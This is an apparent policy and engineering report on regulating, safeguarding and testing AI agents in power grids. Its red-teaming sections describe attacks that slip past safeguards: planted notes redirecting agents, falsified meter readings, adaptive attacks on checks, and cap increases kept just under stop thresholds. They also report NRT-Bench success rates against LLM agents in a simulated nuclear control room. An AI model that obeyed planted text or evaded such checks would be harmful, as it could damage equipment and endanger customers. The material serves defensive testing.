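Britain regulates cybersecurity at its larger energy companies under its own NIS regulations. Thresholds include two gigawatts of capacity for generators and 250,000 customers for networks. Ofgem, the energy regulator, enforces the rules with the government's energy department and assesses companies largely by the outcomes they achieve. The national Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy of May 2026 sets government priorities but doesn't by itself place duties on companies.

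Ofgem has also published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It sets out good practice on governance, risk assessment and staff skills, and is meant to promote AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance does not create a separate AI licence or approval, so a network company that installs an unreliable agent would be accountable under its existing licence and the NIS regulations.

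Australia also relies on general security law. Operators of critical energy assets must maintain a risk management programme and follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. They can choose among several, including one designed for the Australian energy sector. This choice suits companies of different sizes, but it means two utilities using the same agent may face different checks.

China's rules are more prescriptive about network design, requiring one-way isolation devices between a power company's control zone and its office zone. These devices limit what a compromised language model in the office zone could do to equipment, however it behaves, and regulators don't have to decide whether the software counts as AI. The devices also make it harder to send useful results back to the control room.

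### Does AI need its own rules?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules can point to how quickly regulators can apply them. *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes FERC's November 2026 advice to energy traders, which required no new rule. FERC's existing ban on market manipulation applies when software chooses the trades, and a company cannot use its reliance on AI as a defence. FERC recommends that traders test AI-generated strategies against past market data, audit them and keep the prompts and instructions used to train their models.

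A law about AI also has to define AI, and the definition rarely matches the set of systems that are dangerous. ERCOT's forecasts use machine learning, while the relays that disconnect customers follow fixed settings. A rule for AI could add requirements for the forecasts without covering a badly written script that opens breakers.

Such a rule, if written around today's language models, could also be obsolete before it took effect. NERC began revising its standards in 2016 to allow for virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run as several separate computers. FERC approved the 11 modified standards a decade later, in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

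People who want specific rules can also cite this example. Virtualisation required changes to 11 of the CIP standards because their drafters had assumed separate physical machines, so the standards were not truly neutral. AI conflicts with other assumptions the drafters made, such as that users are people and that a computer behaves the same way until someone changes its recorded software.

Specific rules could also address whether an AI system's answers are right, which the CIP standards don't cover. In Konjicija and Peleš's experiment, two models cut costs by switching off spare generators that a real grid would need. This involved no intruder or altered software, so an audit of access and baselines would have found nothing wrong.

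The trading example is also weaker than it looks. FERC can punish manipulation after the event, but a penalty after a blackout comes too late to help the people who lost power. FERC also issued its advice because traders had asked for more guidance, which suggests the general rules were not enough for them.

NERC could solve much of the problem with the agent without a separate AI standard. It could add the model version, the agent's instructions and its permissions to the CIP-010 baseline, and extend the access rules to accounts that no person uses directly. NERC would not need to define AI if it worded both changes to cover any hosted program.

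Extending the CIP standards to every program that informs the next day's plan would bring in much of the office network, and the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover an ordinary demand forecast. The forecasting tool would be better covered by a duty to check the data and forecasts behind important operating decisions, whatever software produced them, but regulators would still have to write that duty.

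## How should safeguards grow with what the AI may do?

A demand forecast on a staff web page and an agent that can change settings in the energy management system need different safeguards, even if the same company supplies both. Using the same controls for both could make the forecast too expensive to run or leave the agent almost unguarded. A utility therefore has to sort its AI uses before choosing safeguards, usually by consequence (the harm that could follow if the system is wrong, slow or unavailable) and autonomy (how far it may act without a person's approval).

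### Sorting by consequence

The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sorts grid AI into four consequence levels. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the workbook for electric utilities.

| Consequence | What a failure could cause | Examples in the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less efficient work, missed savings | Predictive maintenance, field workers' mobile tools |
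| Moderate | Financial loss, slower response to problems | Demand forecasting, crew dispatch |
| High | Long outages, damaged equipment, danger to people | Dispatch of solar panels and batteries, wildfire detection |
| Highest | Cascading outages, immediate danger | Real-time control of protection or voltage without a person |

A utility needs to adapt these ratings to its own operations. Forecasting is rated moderate because planners usually have hours or days to correct a bad forecast, but false forecasts led to power cuts in Chen and colleagues' simulations, where the operator could not start another power station in time. Crew dispatch is also rated moderate, because dispatchers can override it. Yet the workbook rates outage management systems as high, partly because misdirected crews could delay power to hospitals. An agent that sorts outage reports fits both categories, so its rating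 depends on what the utility lets it do during a storm.

A tool with no autonomy can still have serious consequences. A wildfire detector may only alert staff, but a missed fire can kill people, and a false alarm can lead a utility to cut power to customers who depend on medical equipment. Eskins, Garcia and Rivera, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also use two dimensions for autonomous controls in nuclear plants, the level of autonomy and the objective of the task.

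### Four levels of autonomy

*SAFERai*, the Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) plan for a risk framework for AI in the power sector, lists four levels of AI use: advisory, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. EPRI wants safeguards to become stronger as consequences, system access, write authority and operational reach increase, but its published plan doesn't define the four levels.

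Scales of AI autonomy from related fields can help match safeguards to what the AI may do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, distinguishes AI that only proposes actions, AI that acts once a person approves each action, and AI that acts alone within a preset range of reversible actions while a person can stop it. At the highest level, people find out what the AI did only afterwards or not at all. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on critical infrastructure, keeps preset safety limits and a fallback even where no person takes part.

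The table combines these definitions with recommended safeguards from several sources. Each level also needs the safeguards of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose, while a person decides and acts | Day-ahead demand forecast | Read-only data, logs of inputs and outputs, checks for drift, a conventional method to fall back on |
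| Supervised action | Carry out a change after a person approves it | Agent that drafts new repair priorities | Its own account with narrow write access, fixed checks before approval, enough time to review, a way to undo changes |
| Guarded autonomy | Make reversible changes within preset limits | Adjusting solar inverters on one local line | Limits enforced outside the AI, a cap on the speed of change, live supervision with a stop control, automatic fallback |
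| Exceptional autonomous use | Act without waiting for a person, in a named situation | Running a microgrid that a storm has cut off from the control room | Senior approval that expires, protection equipment independent of the AI, a fallback that works without communications |

A high-consequence use may need safeguards from further down the table. The wildfire detector, for example, is advisory, but staff have to watch its alerts around the clock and need a second way to confirm a fire.

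The level of safeguards depends on what the utility permits the AI to do, which *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats as a separate question from what the model can do. A utility can adopt a more capable model without giving it more freedom. The framework also considers whether people can undo an action. It counts an agent's saved changes to a code repository as reversible, but not the commands an agent generates and executes for an industrial chemical process. On a grid, an operator can reset an inverter within seconds but can't undo the damage to a transformer that overheated in the meantime.

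A utility can assign a level only if it knows whether the AI has write access, and many organisations don't know. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for industrial automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. The AI platform provider, the cloud host and the equipment maker each know their own part of the system, but the survey report found that none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands.

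The SANS Institute presented the results with OPSWAT, a security vendor, and the survey covered industry in general, so the percentages may not hold for utilities. The uncertainty matters more than the figures, because a system that staff consider advisory could already be changing equipment. A utility can check for this by tracing each connection and permission between the AI and a controller, and should block any write path the task doesn't need.

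### The nine agencies' principles

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies set out four principles for AI in operational technology:

1. Understand AI. Staff learn how these systems fail, and the utility agrees with its suppliers who is responsible for what.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. An established tool may already meet the need with less risk.
3. Establish governance and assurance. The utility assigns responsibilities, adds AI to its existing security processes and tests it.
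4. Build in oversight and safe failure. Staff monitor the system and have a way to continue without it.

For the second principle, the agencies give a fictional example of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants 25% less downtime, but it also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. The bandwidth limit is easy to forget, but even a tool that only reads data can slow the network operators depend on.

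The agencies also recommend specific mechanisms, such as pushing data out of the OT network instead of letting the AI fetch it. If a cloud service logs in to collect transformer temperatures, an intruder who takes over the service gains a way into the control network. Under the recommendation, a computer inside the OT network sends selected readings to a holding server outside, and the AI reads them there. This works well when the AI only gives advice that a person reads on a screen. An agent with write access needs a path back in, so pushing data out protects the riskiest systems least. It also doesn't ensure that the readings are accurate.

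The agencies advise logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. In the earlier outage example, this would let investigators see that the agent had changed the repair queue, and the utility could suspend the agent's account without locking out any dispatchers. If the log also kept the agent's inputs, investigators could find the planted sentence. Logging wouldn't prevent the bad edit, but it would help investigators find similar edits faster.

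Operating bounds are limits on safe behaviour that the utility sets in advance. When the AI exceeds them, or its accuracy falls below a threshold, control returns to conventional automation or to people. The fallback also has to work when the AI service stops responding. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes how attackers can cause this by sending automated requests until the organisation has used up its token allowance. The October 2026 guidance tells operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready.

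A fallback should not depend on the same data as the AI. If a false meter reading misleads the AI controller, it will also mislead a conventional controller that uses that meter.

Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, sometimes with features that need an internet connection. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that let the operator decide when to disable AI features. They also suggest asking whether the product works without continuous access to the maker's cloud. Before signing, a utility should check that the device still does its basic job with the AI off.

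CISA and its partners warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. Under this advice, a model could search old maintenance records but should not decide whether a line is dead before a crew touches it. The advice is harder to apply when a model summarises the records a supervisor uses to make that decision, because a summary that leaves out one faulty switch could be just as dangerous as a wrong decision by the model.

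The guidance is voluntary, and its four principles are general enough that two utilities could both claim to follow them while using very different controls. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies added guidance on AI agents, warning that agents can gain excessive privileges and make it harder to tell who is accountable. ExecutiveGov reports that the new guidance urges organisations to introduce agents gradually and maintain human oversight.

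### A voltage command and a fixed rule

Operating bounds are easiest to understand through a small calculation. Suppose an AI system adjusts solar inverters on a local line. Inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, which delivers no net energy but raises or lowers the voltage. The voltage drop along the line is roughly

voltage drop ≈ RP + XQ

R is the line's resistance, and X is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current caused by the line's magnetic field. P is the ordinary power flowing to the customers at the far end, and Q is the reactive power flowing in the same direction. Engineers express these quantities and voltage as fractions of standard values, so a voltage of 1.00 is normal. In this example, R is 0.05, X is 0.08, P is 0.4 and the source voltage is 1.00. The utility wants to keep the customers' voltage at or above 0.95.

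The AI proposes inverter settings that would make Q equal 0.2. Before the command reaches the inverters, a separate program calculates the drop:

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.020 + 0.016 = 0.036

The customers' voltage would be 0.964, so the program allows the change. Later, perhaps because a false reading makes the voltage look too high, the AI proposes a Q of 0.5. The drop would be 0.020 + 0.040 = 0.060, which would leave the voltage at 0.94, so the program refuses the change.

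The program has no learned parameters and reads no text, so a planted sentence can't change its output. Engineers can also work out in advance what it will allow. At this demand, it accepts any Q up to 0.375. But the formula leaves out some smaller effects, and a fuller calculation at that limit gives a voltage of about 0.947, which is too low. Raising the program's threshold to 0.955 solves the problem for this line at this demand.

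The utility also has to decide what happens after a refusal. The inverters could keep their last accepted setting while an operator gets an alert, but that setting may become unsuitable as demand changes. After several refusals, conventional voltage control should take over.

### What the rule can't catch

Each of these cases gets past the original rule, which has a threshold of 0.95:

| Situation | What the rule calculates | Actual voltage, by the same formula |
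|---|---|---|
| A false reading shows demand as 0.4 when it is 0.8, and the AI proposes Q = 0.3 | 0.956, allowed | 0.936 |
| Crews have moved the customers to a line half as long again, and the AI proposes Q = 0.2 | 0.964, allowed | 0.946 |
| Demand rises to 0.7 while Q is 0.2, and the AI proposes nothing | No calculation | 0.949 |
| The AI switches Q between 0 and 0.35 every few seconds | 0.98 and 0.952, both allowed | Swings between the two |

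Better data would help with the first two cases. The rule could compare demand readings from two separate sources, and staff could update R and X whenever crews switch a line. The third case needs an alarm on the voltage itself, because the program only checks proposals. For the fourth, the SANS report recommends limiting how fast values can change. It also recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits, flagging values outside the normal operating range, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

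Even so, each check covers only a problem someone foresaw. A proposal can keep the voltage within limits and still overload the line, since raising reactive power (Q) from 0 to 0.35 increases the current by about a third. A voltage-only check would also have missed the loss of reserve in Konjicija and Peleš's experiment.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues for building the grid's constraints into how software makes decisions instead of relying on checks afterwards. In the voltage example, the AI could supply only a demand forecast, and a conventional optimiser could choose Q from the permitted range. The optimiser would never choose a value that its own calculation ruled out. But it would rely on the same demand reading, so a false reading could still lead to an unsafe setting.

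### When a person has to approve

Supervised action depends on people noticing when the AI is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes them less likely to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people in settings such as aviation follow bad advice from automation and overlook problems it fails to flag. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

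Control-room software encourages operators to approve a change if approving it takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation.

Other research suggests the problem is smaller among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and had good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

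Training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the United States Military Academy was less prone to it than the general public. Grid operators are also trained professionals, but this comparison did not test how they perform during a storm at night.

There is little direct evidence from control rooms because few use AI decision-support tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first such tools in a transmission operator's control room, and their use there as still in its infancy. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Choosing between plans could keep operators more engaged than approving a single recommendation, although all the plans could share the same mistake.

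Workload is a more certain problem. If an agent drafts 300 changes during an eight-hour storm shift, a dispatcher who did nothing else would have 96 seconds to review each one. If 1% of the drafts are wrong, the dispatcher has to find three bad ones among the 300. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets conditions for operators and doesn't count an operator who can't meet them as oversight. A utility could apply the same principle by limiting how many changes an agent may submit per hour and leaving the rest in the ordinary queue.

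False alarms wear down attention in a similar way. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 readings a day, two of which show real faults. It catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Operators then get about 12 alarms a day, ten of them false, even though the detector classifies 99% of readings correctly. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

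Someone could also forge the approval. Help Net Security reports that plants often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, and voice-cloning tools now need less recorded speech to imitate someone. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfake-assisted attempts to deceive site staff. An approval should therefore come through the operator's own login and apply only to the exact change shown on the screen.

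An event as fast as the Iberian cascade leaves no time for human approval, so the grid has to rely on fixed limits and protective relays.

Operators who have lost their manual skills may also be unable to take over when the AI fails, and companies in many sectors already have little capacity to work by hand. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, as reported by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The figure doesn't show that AI caused the weakness, and it isn't specific to power companies, but a utility should not assume that its written manual procedure works. Regular shifts with the AI switched off would test the procedure and keep operators in practice,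 though operation would be somewhat less efficient on those days.

### What Cognito asks a utility to decide

The Cognito workbook takes a utility through five steps: finding a problem worth solving, choosing an AI use, assessing risk and readiness, planning the project, and selecting controls. Its risk questions ask managers to write down decisions that they might otherwise leave to the supplier. For the voltage controller, the answers might look like this:

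| Question in the workbook | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What will the AI decide? | The reactive power of the inverters on one line |
| What remains with people? | The voltage limits, line switching and changes to the fixed rule |
| When should the AI stop and alert someone? | After three refusals in a row, or when two meters disagree |
| What is the worst state if it fails completely? | The inverters hold an outdated setting and the voltage falls below 0.95 |
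| Can operators take over smoothly? | Yes, conventional control starts without a restart |
| Who can shut it down? | Any operator on shift, without a manager's approval |

The workbook includes questions about how the AI could become unavailable, inaccurate or slow, what harm would follow, and how staff would notice. Optional questions cover what would happen if the utility kept its present methods. Jones and colleagues don't supply the answers, and they state that the section on controls isn't a compliance checklist.

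The scoring method can miss serious risks because it adds scores across categories. Users rate the possible harm from 0 to 5 in nine categories and add the scores. A total of 0 to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high, and the workbook requires its deeper risk analysis only for medium and high. An AI tool could score the maximum for safety, loss of service and one other category and still rate as low risk, with a total of 15, if it scored 0 in the other six.

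A large blackout would usually score in several categories, because lost service, outage duration and reliability statistics each have their own, while a fatal accident has only one category for the injury itself. If a field worker's mobile tool wrongly identified live equipment as dead, the error might score 5 for safety, 3 for reputation and 2 for cost, a total of 10. The separate catalogue of uses would not necessarily correct this, because it also rates these tools as low consequence, assuming that experienced technicians check the tools' output.

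A utility could fix this by requiring the deeper analysis for any use that scores 4 or 5 for safety, whatever its total score. It would also have to check that technicians test the equipment themselves before touching it.

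## How can an AI system be tested before it reaches the grid?

Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to manage the solar panels on one local network. On sunny days the panels can push the voltage above its limit, so the utility caps how much power they may export. The agent sets a new cap every five minutes. It uses a forecast of sunshine and demand, along with a language model that reads crews' notes and panel owners' requests. A fixed rule outside the AI checks each cap before it reaches the inverters. A cap that is too low reduces the owners' income, and one that is too high can damage customers' equipment.

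CISA and its partner agencies advise testing AI first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then on the live system. Crude tests come first because engineers can repeat them quickly. For the solar agent, this means five stages of testing.

### From recorded data to a live line

The cheapest test uses recorded data. The utility feeds last year's readings to the agent in order and compares its forecasts with what happened. This shows how accurate the forecasts are and how the agent handles missing readings. The test can't show what a different cap would have done to the voltage, because the records contain only the caps that operators chose.

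Past records also contain few emergencies. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, found that AI models of the grid performed well in normal conditions but lost significant accuracy after a single line disconnected. The utility should score unusual days separately, since a yearly average can hide poor results on those days. The test readings should come from a later period than the training data. If developers pick them at random, the training data will include almost identical readings from five minutes earlier, and the score will overstate the model's accuracy.

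A simulator can calculate the voltage that any cap would produce, and it can simulate line failures and false readings without harming anyone. But it tests the agent only against the simulator's description of the grid. If the fixed rule uses the same description, their results will match even where both are wrong.

Xia avoided this problem by building two models of a 123-bus test network with 26 solar installations. One stood in for the real grid. The agents and the safety checks saw only the other, the operator's version, which could contain mistakes, such as a solar installation recorded on the wrong one of the network's three phases.

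Xia then submitted 1,654 requests to raise export caps, about half of which would have pushed the voltage just over the limit. When an attacker falsified the solar installations' readings, a check that simulated each request and looked for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe ones. A check that also used customers' smart meters approved 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of the safe requests. It would probably reject a smaller share of safe requests in everyday use, because all the safe requests in Xia's test came within 1% of the limit.

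A simple simulator may not model how real inverters round numbers, respond late and sometimes reject commands. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real inverters and controllers to a simulator, which calculates the grid's response and feeds the resulting voltages back to the devices. The engineers can then unplug a cable or delay a message and see whether the inverters return to a safe setting. CISA suggests using virtualised controllers (software copies of real controllers) when physical effects don't matter. These allow faster testing than real hardware, which runs in real time and can test only 288 of the solar agent's decisions a day.

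In the next stage, often called shadow running, the agent receives live readings alongside the operators, but its caps go only to a log. For the first time it has to deal with the utility's own late data, mislabelled meters and hurried notes. When the agent and the operators choose different caps, engineers should simulate both, because the operators may be wrong. Shadow running can't show how the grid would have responded to the agent's caps, or whether operators would come to rely on the agent too much. It is also a poor test of security, since an attacker gains little by misleading a system that controls nothing.

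In limited live use, the agent controls one line within a narrow range of caps, and a person on duty can restore the previous setting. Engineers check whether the measured voltage matches the simulator's prediction. If it doesn't, the earlier simulation results are also in doubt, and the agent should go back to simulation. A trial on one line can't show what would happen if the same agent controlled a hundred lines and raised all their caps in the same five minutes.

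The utility should decide what counts as a pass before each stage starts, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. For the solar agent, reasonable passes might be:

| Stage | Pass |
|---|---|
| Recorded data | The forecast beats the current method overall, and also on the sunniest days and after outages |
| Simulation | No voltage violation in about 315,000 varied trials, and none after the loss of any one line |
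| Real hardware attached | The inverters return to a safe setting after every lost, late or repeated message |
| Alongside operators | No cap that would have broken a limit, from early spring to autumn |
| Limited live use | Measured voltages match predictions within meter error, and operators take over smoothly in unannounced drills |

### How many clean trials are enough?

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each decision has the same small chance p of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

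(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would have had less than about a 5% chance of happening.

The solar agent makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. To show fewer than one failure a year, testers need p to be below 1/105,120, which takes 3 × 105,120, or about 315,000, clean trials. Shorter tests support much weaker claims:

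| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3,150 |
| 8,640 (30 days of decisions) | 0.035% | About 36 |
| 105,120 (one year) | 0.0029% | 3 |
| 315,360 (three years) | 0.00095% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need almost 500,000 trials to support the same claim.

One hardware rig would need three years to run 315,360 trials, so only simulation can supply that many. Simulation is still expensive if the agent uses a large language model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 47 cents per case in Mansutti and colleagues' experiment, and at that rate the trials would cost about $148,000.

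The formula also overstates the evidence from similar trials. Two decisions on the same cloudless afternoon are almost the same test. If each day counts as one trial, a month without failures shows only that the agent fails on fewer than about 10% of days.

Trials must also resemble real use before testers can turn the results into a yearly failure rate. Xia's 3.1% is a share of deliberately difficult requests during an attack. To estimate yearly failures from it, a utility would need to know how often attacks happen and how many unsafe requests each attack would involve.

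### An attacker doesn't choose at random

The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for an input that causes one and then reuses it. Suppose one crew note in a million would make the agent lift every cap. Testers who try 315,000 random notes have about a 27% chance of finding such a note. An attacker who finds one can send it every day, so its rarity among ordinary notes no longer protects the utility. The attacker's attempts also aren't independent, because each failed attempt helps the attacker choose the next one.

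Testers therefore search for failures instead of sampling. They give a team a stated level of access and number of attempts, let it adapt to the defences, and record how much effort its first successful attack took.

Xia's tests of a smart-meter check show how much results depend on whether attacks are adapted to the defence. Xia designed attacks against the check and found that false readings could make a request's effect on the voltage look too small. Xia fixed this by calculating the effect from the caps the operator had set instead of the panels' reported output. Attacks adapted to the repaired check still got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 3.1% for the original attack, so a utility that had seen only the 3.1% would have badly overestimated its protection. The adapted attacks got 78% through a rival defence that fed the same meter readings into the state estimator.

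A report on such a search should state the conditions along with the result. For example, it might state that four testers who had the model's parameters made 5,000 attempts in two weeks, and that no unsafe cap reached an inverter. There is no way to convert this result into a number of failures per year.

Engineers can make a stronger claim about the fixed rule because it has only a few inputs. A program can test it on every combination of demand and cap in small steps, which leaves little for an attacker to find as long as the readings the rule receives are accurate.

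### Red-teaming a forecast and an agent

Red-teaming means trying, with authorisation, to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. To red-team the solar agent's forecast, testers alter weather data and meter readings by amounts that staff would be unlikely to notice, and judge each change by its effect on the voltage.

Comparing skilled attacks with cruder ones shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's skill. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested AI controllers that had done well in grid-operation competitions. The adversaries could attack only once every 50 steps, and some used cruder attacks, disconnecting lines at random or favouring heavily loaded ones.

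An agent needs a different kind of test from a language model that only answers questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a red team tries to elicit harmful text from a language model, but harmful actions from an agent. The solar agent could give a panel owner a polite, correct reply while a tool call sent other customers' data elsewhere, so testers have to examine the tool calls as well as the replies.

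They should also attack the safeguards. An attacker might disguise text to pass an input filter, persuade the operator to approve an action, or keep each change just below the threshold that triggers an automatic stop. For the solar agent, the last method could mean raising a cap a little every five minutes until the voltage passes its limit.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all using the same language model, ran the plant in roles such as reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker posing as, for example, a manager or a supplier sent them up to ten messages per session. The attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this, so no one had to judge the text.

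| Model | Success of 149 recorded attack sessions | Success of new attacks generated for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |

The two sets of attacks covered different mixes of scenarios, so the columns are not directly comparable, but Claude Haiku 4.5 looked safer than GPT-5.4 mini on the recorded attacks and much less safe on the new ones. A utility that chose a model by its score on a fixed list of attacks could easily choose the wrong one. The recorded attacks also don't reliably rank the four models. With 149 sessions, the 95% ranges for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 5% to 14%) and Gemma (about 8% to 18%) overlap.

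Fifty of the 149 attack sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of different models could veto each other's unsafe actions, though they warn that an adaptive attacker might target the weakest member.

The safeguards' effect also varied by model. Adding ten layers of safeguards, including a check on senders' signatures and a two-person rule for major actions, reduced the new attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Lee and colleagues think the safeguards may work only when they can recognise the format of a model's actions. A supplier's figure for the share of attacks a safeguard blocks is therefore unreliable until testers have tried the safeguard with the model the utility will use.

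The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a program stood in for the person who approves major actions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real operator would have stopped the attacks.

### What testers need from the supplier

Red-teaming a hosted model without the supplier's help gives weak results. For the solar agent, the testers would need:

- the exact version of the model, and a promise not to change it during the test
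- the agent's instructions, its tools and the permissions of its account
- the forecast model's parameters, or enough queries to build a good imitation
- complete logs of inputs and tool calls
- a way to switch off the supplier's external safeguards, so that they can test the model and the safeguards separately
- written permission to attack, because the supplier might otherwise close the account for abuse

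Suppliers may refuse some of this access to protect their products. The test report should then state what the testers could not access, since an intruder who stole the model would have more access than they did. CISA also advises working with suppliers to understand how they tested the product, including whether they covered the operating systems and protocols it depends on.

### Keeping tests away from live equipment

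An agent under test can do damage if its tools reach real equipment. The test copy needs its own accounts and passwords. If it uses live ones, a wrong network address is enough for it to change a real cap.

Lee and colleagues ran their whole control room in one container, a closed software package, with no internet access, so that attack code could not get out. The solar agent is harder to isolate because its language model runs on the supplier's servers. Testers can allow that one outgoing connection and block all others. They also have to block indirect routes, such as text messages to customers, tickets in the real work-order system, and the manufacturer's internet service, which a test-bench inverter may contact by itself. Engineers should check the isolation before testing by trying to reach a live controller from inside the test environment.

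CISA warns against exposing production data in test environments. A network diagram copied to a poorly guarded test server is as useful to a thief as the original. Testers can remove customers' names and addresses without affecting the results, but they need realistic electrical values.

During shadow running, the agent can't be completely separated from the control network because it needs live readings. A one-way link delivers them without giving the agent a path back. The utility gives up that protection when limited live use begins, so equipment the agent can't change has to enforce the narrow range of caps.

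### What grid benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets buyers compare systems. Most benchmarks of AI on grid work measure skill. *PowerBench* (2026), for example, found that language models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to combine data from several. Many failures happened after the model had retrieved the data it needed, so better search tools alone would not fix them.

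Mylonas and colleagues come closer to measuring safety. In their test of paired line outages, they also calculate a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases that the agent leaves out of its report or includes without a supporting calculation. They count the worst 5% of pairs, 52 of 1,035, as dangerous. An agent gets no credit for a correct guess, which is a sensible rule for work that another engineer has to check.

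However, nobody attacks the agent in that test, and Xia notes that it never receives corrupted data, so an agent could score perfectly and still accept every false reading. *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations* (Hammadia, Rea and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can talk a grid assistant out of its safeguards, using NERC's standards as the reference. Because this tests an assistant's answers, a utility would still need a test like Xia's for a system that changes equipment settings.

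Published benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because developers may train their next model on the questions and answers. Mylonas and colleagues allow for a sealed version, in which a separate host keeps the answers and test cases hidden. A utility could build a private test set from its own past incidents, which no supplier would have seen.

### Public test facilities

Few utilities could build all of these tests themselves. In the United States, the Energy Department's AI-FORTS programme does much of the public work. It covers AI-enabled attacks and the security of AI in energy systems, and it develops AI tools for defenders, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*.

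The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir testbed in April 2026. According to *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities, suppliers and researchers can upload an AI model and run various attacks on it. The results estimate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. Users can also see how much more robust one model is than another. Mjölnir would be suitable for testing the solar agent's forecast, but the announcement doesn't list any tested models, attacks or results. A utility would have to ask whether a model scored well by resisting random errors or by resisting an adaptive attacker.

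Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. Testers can vary one or more parts of the system, such as its instructions or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task progressively harder until the model fails. With the solar agent, they might make planted notes increasingly persuasive and record when the agent first raises a cap it should have left alone. The department released no results with this announcement either.

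In its STAISYS project, Sandia National Laboratories will attack AI inside emulated energy systems and plans to map the steps in an attack on AI. The planned statistical analysis would address a weakness of many published experiments, which run too few trials to show how uncertain their results are. Sandia announced the funding only in August 2026 and has so far described only the project's goals.

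Idaho National Laboratory can test AI systems on full-scale equipment. Its voluntary programme for AI in grid operations, described in *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025), can use a dedicated test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Suppliers at the programme's first workshop were eager to sell AI tools, but many admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. When Huffman wrote, the programme's working groups had not yet developed test procedures.

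*Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from NLR, another US national laboratory, covers work closer to the solar example. NLR and its partners are building AI that detects and limits attacks on groups of small generators. They are also building a hardware-in-the-loop testbed and a software environment for red-teaming the AI.

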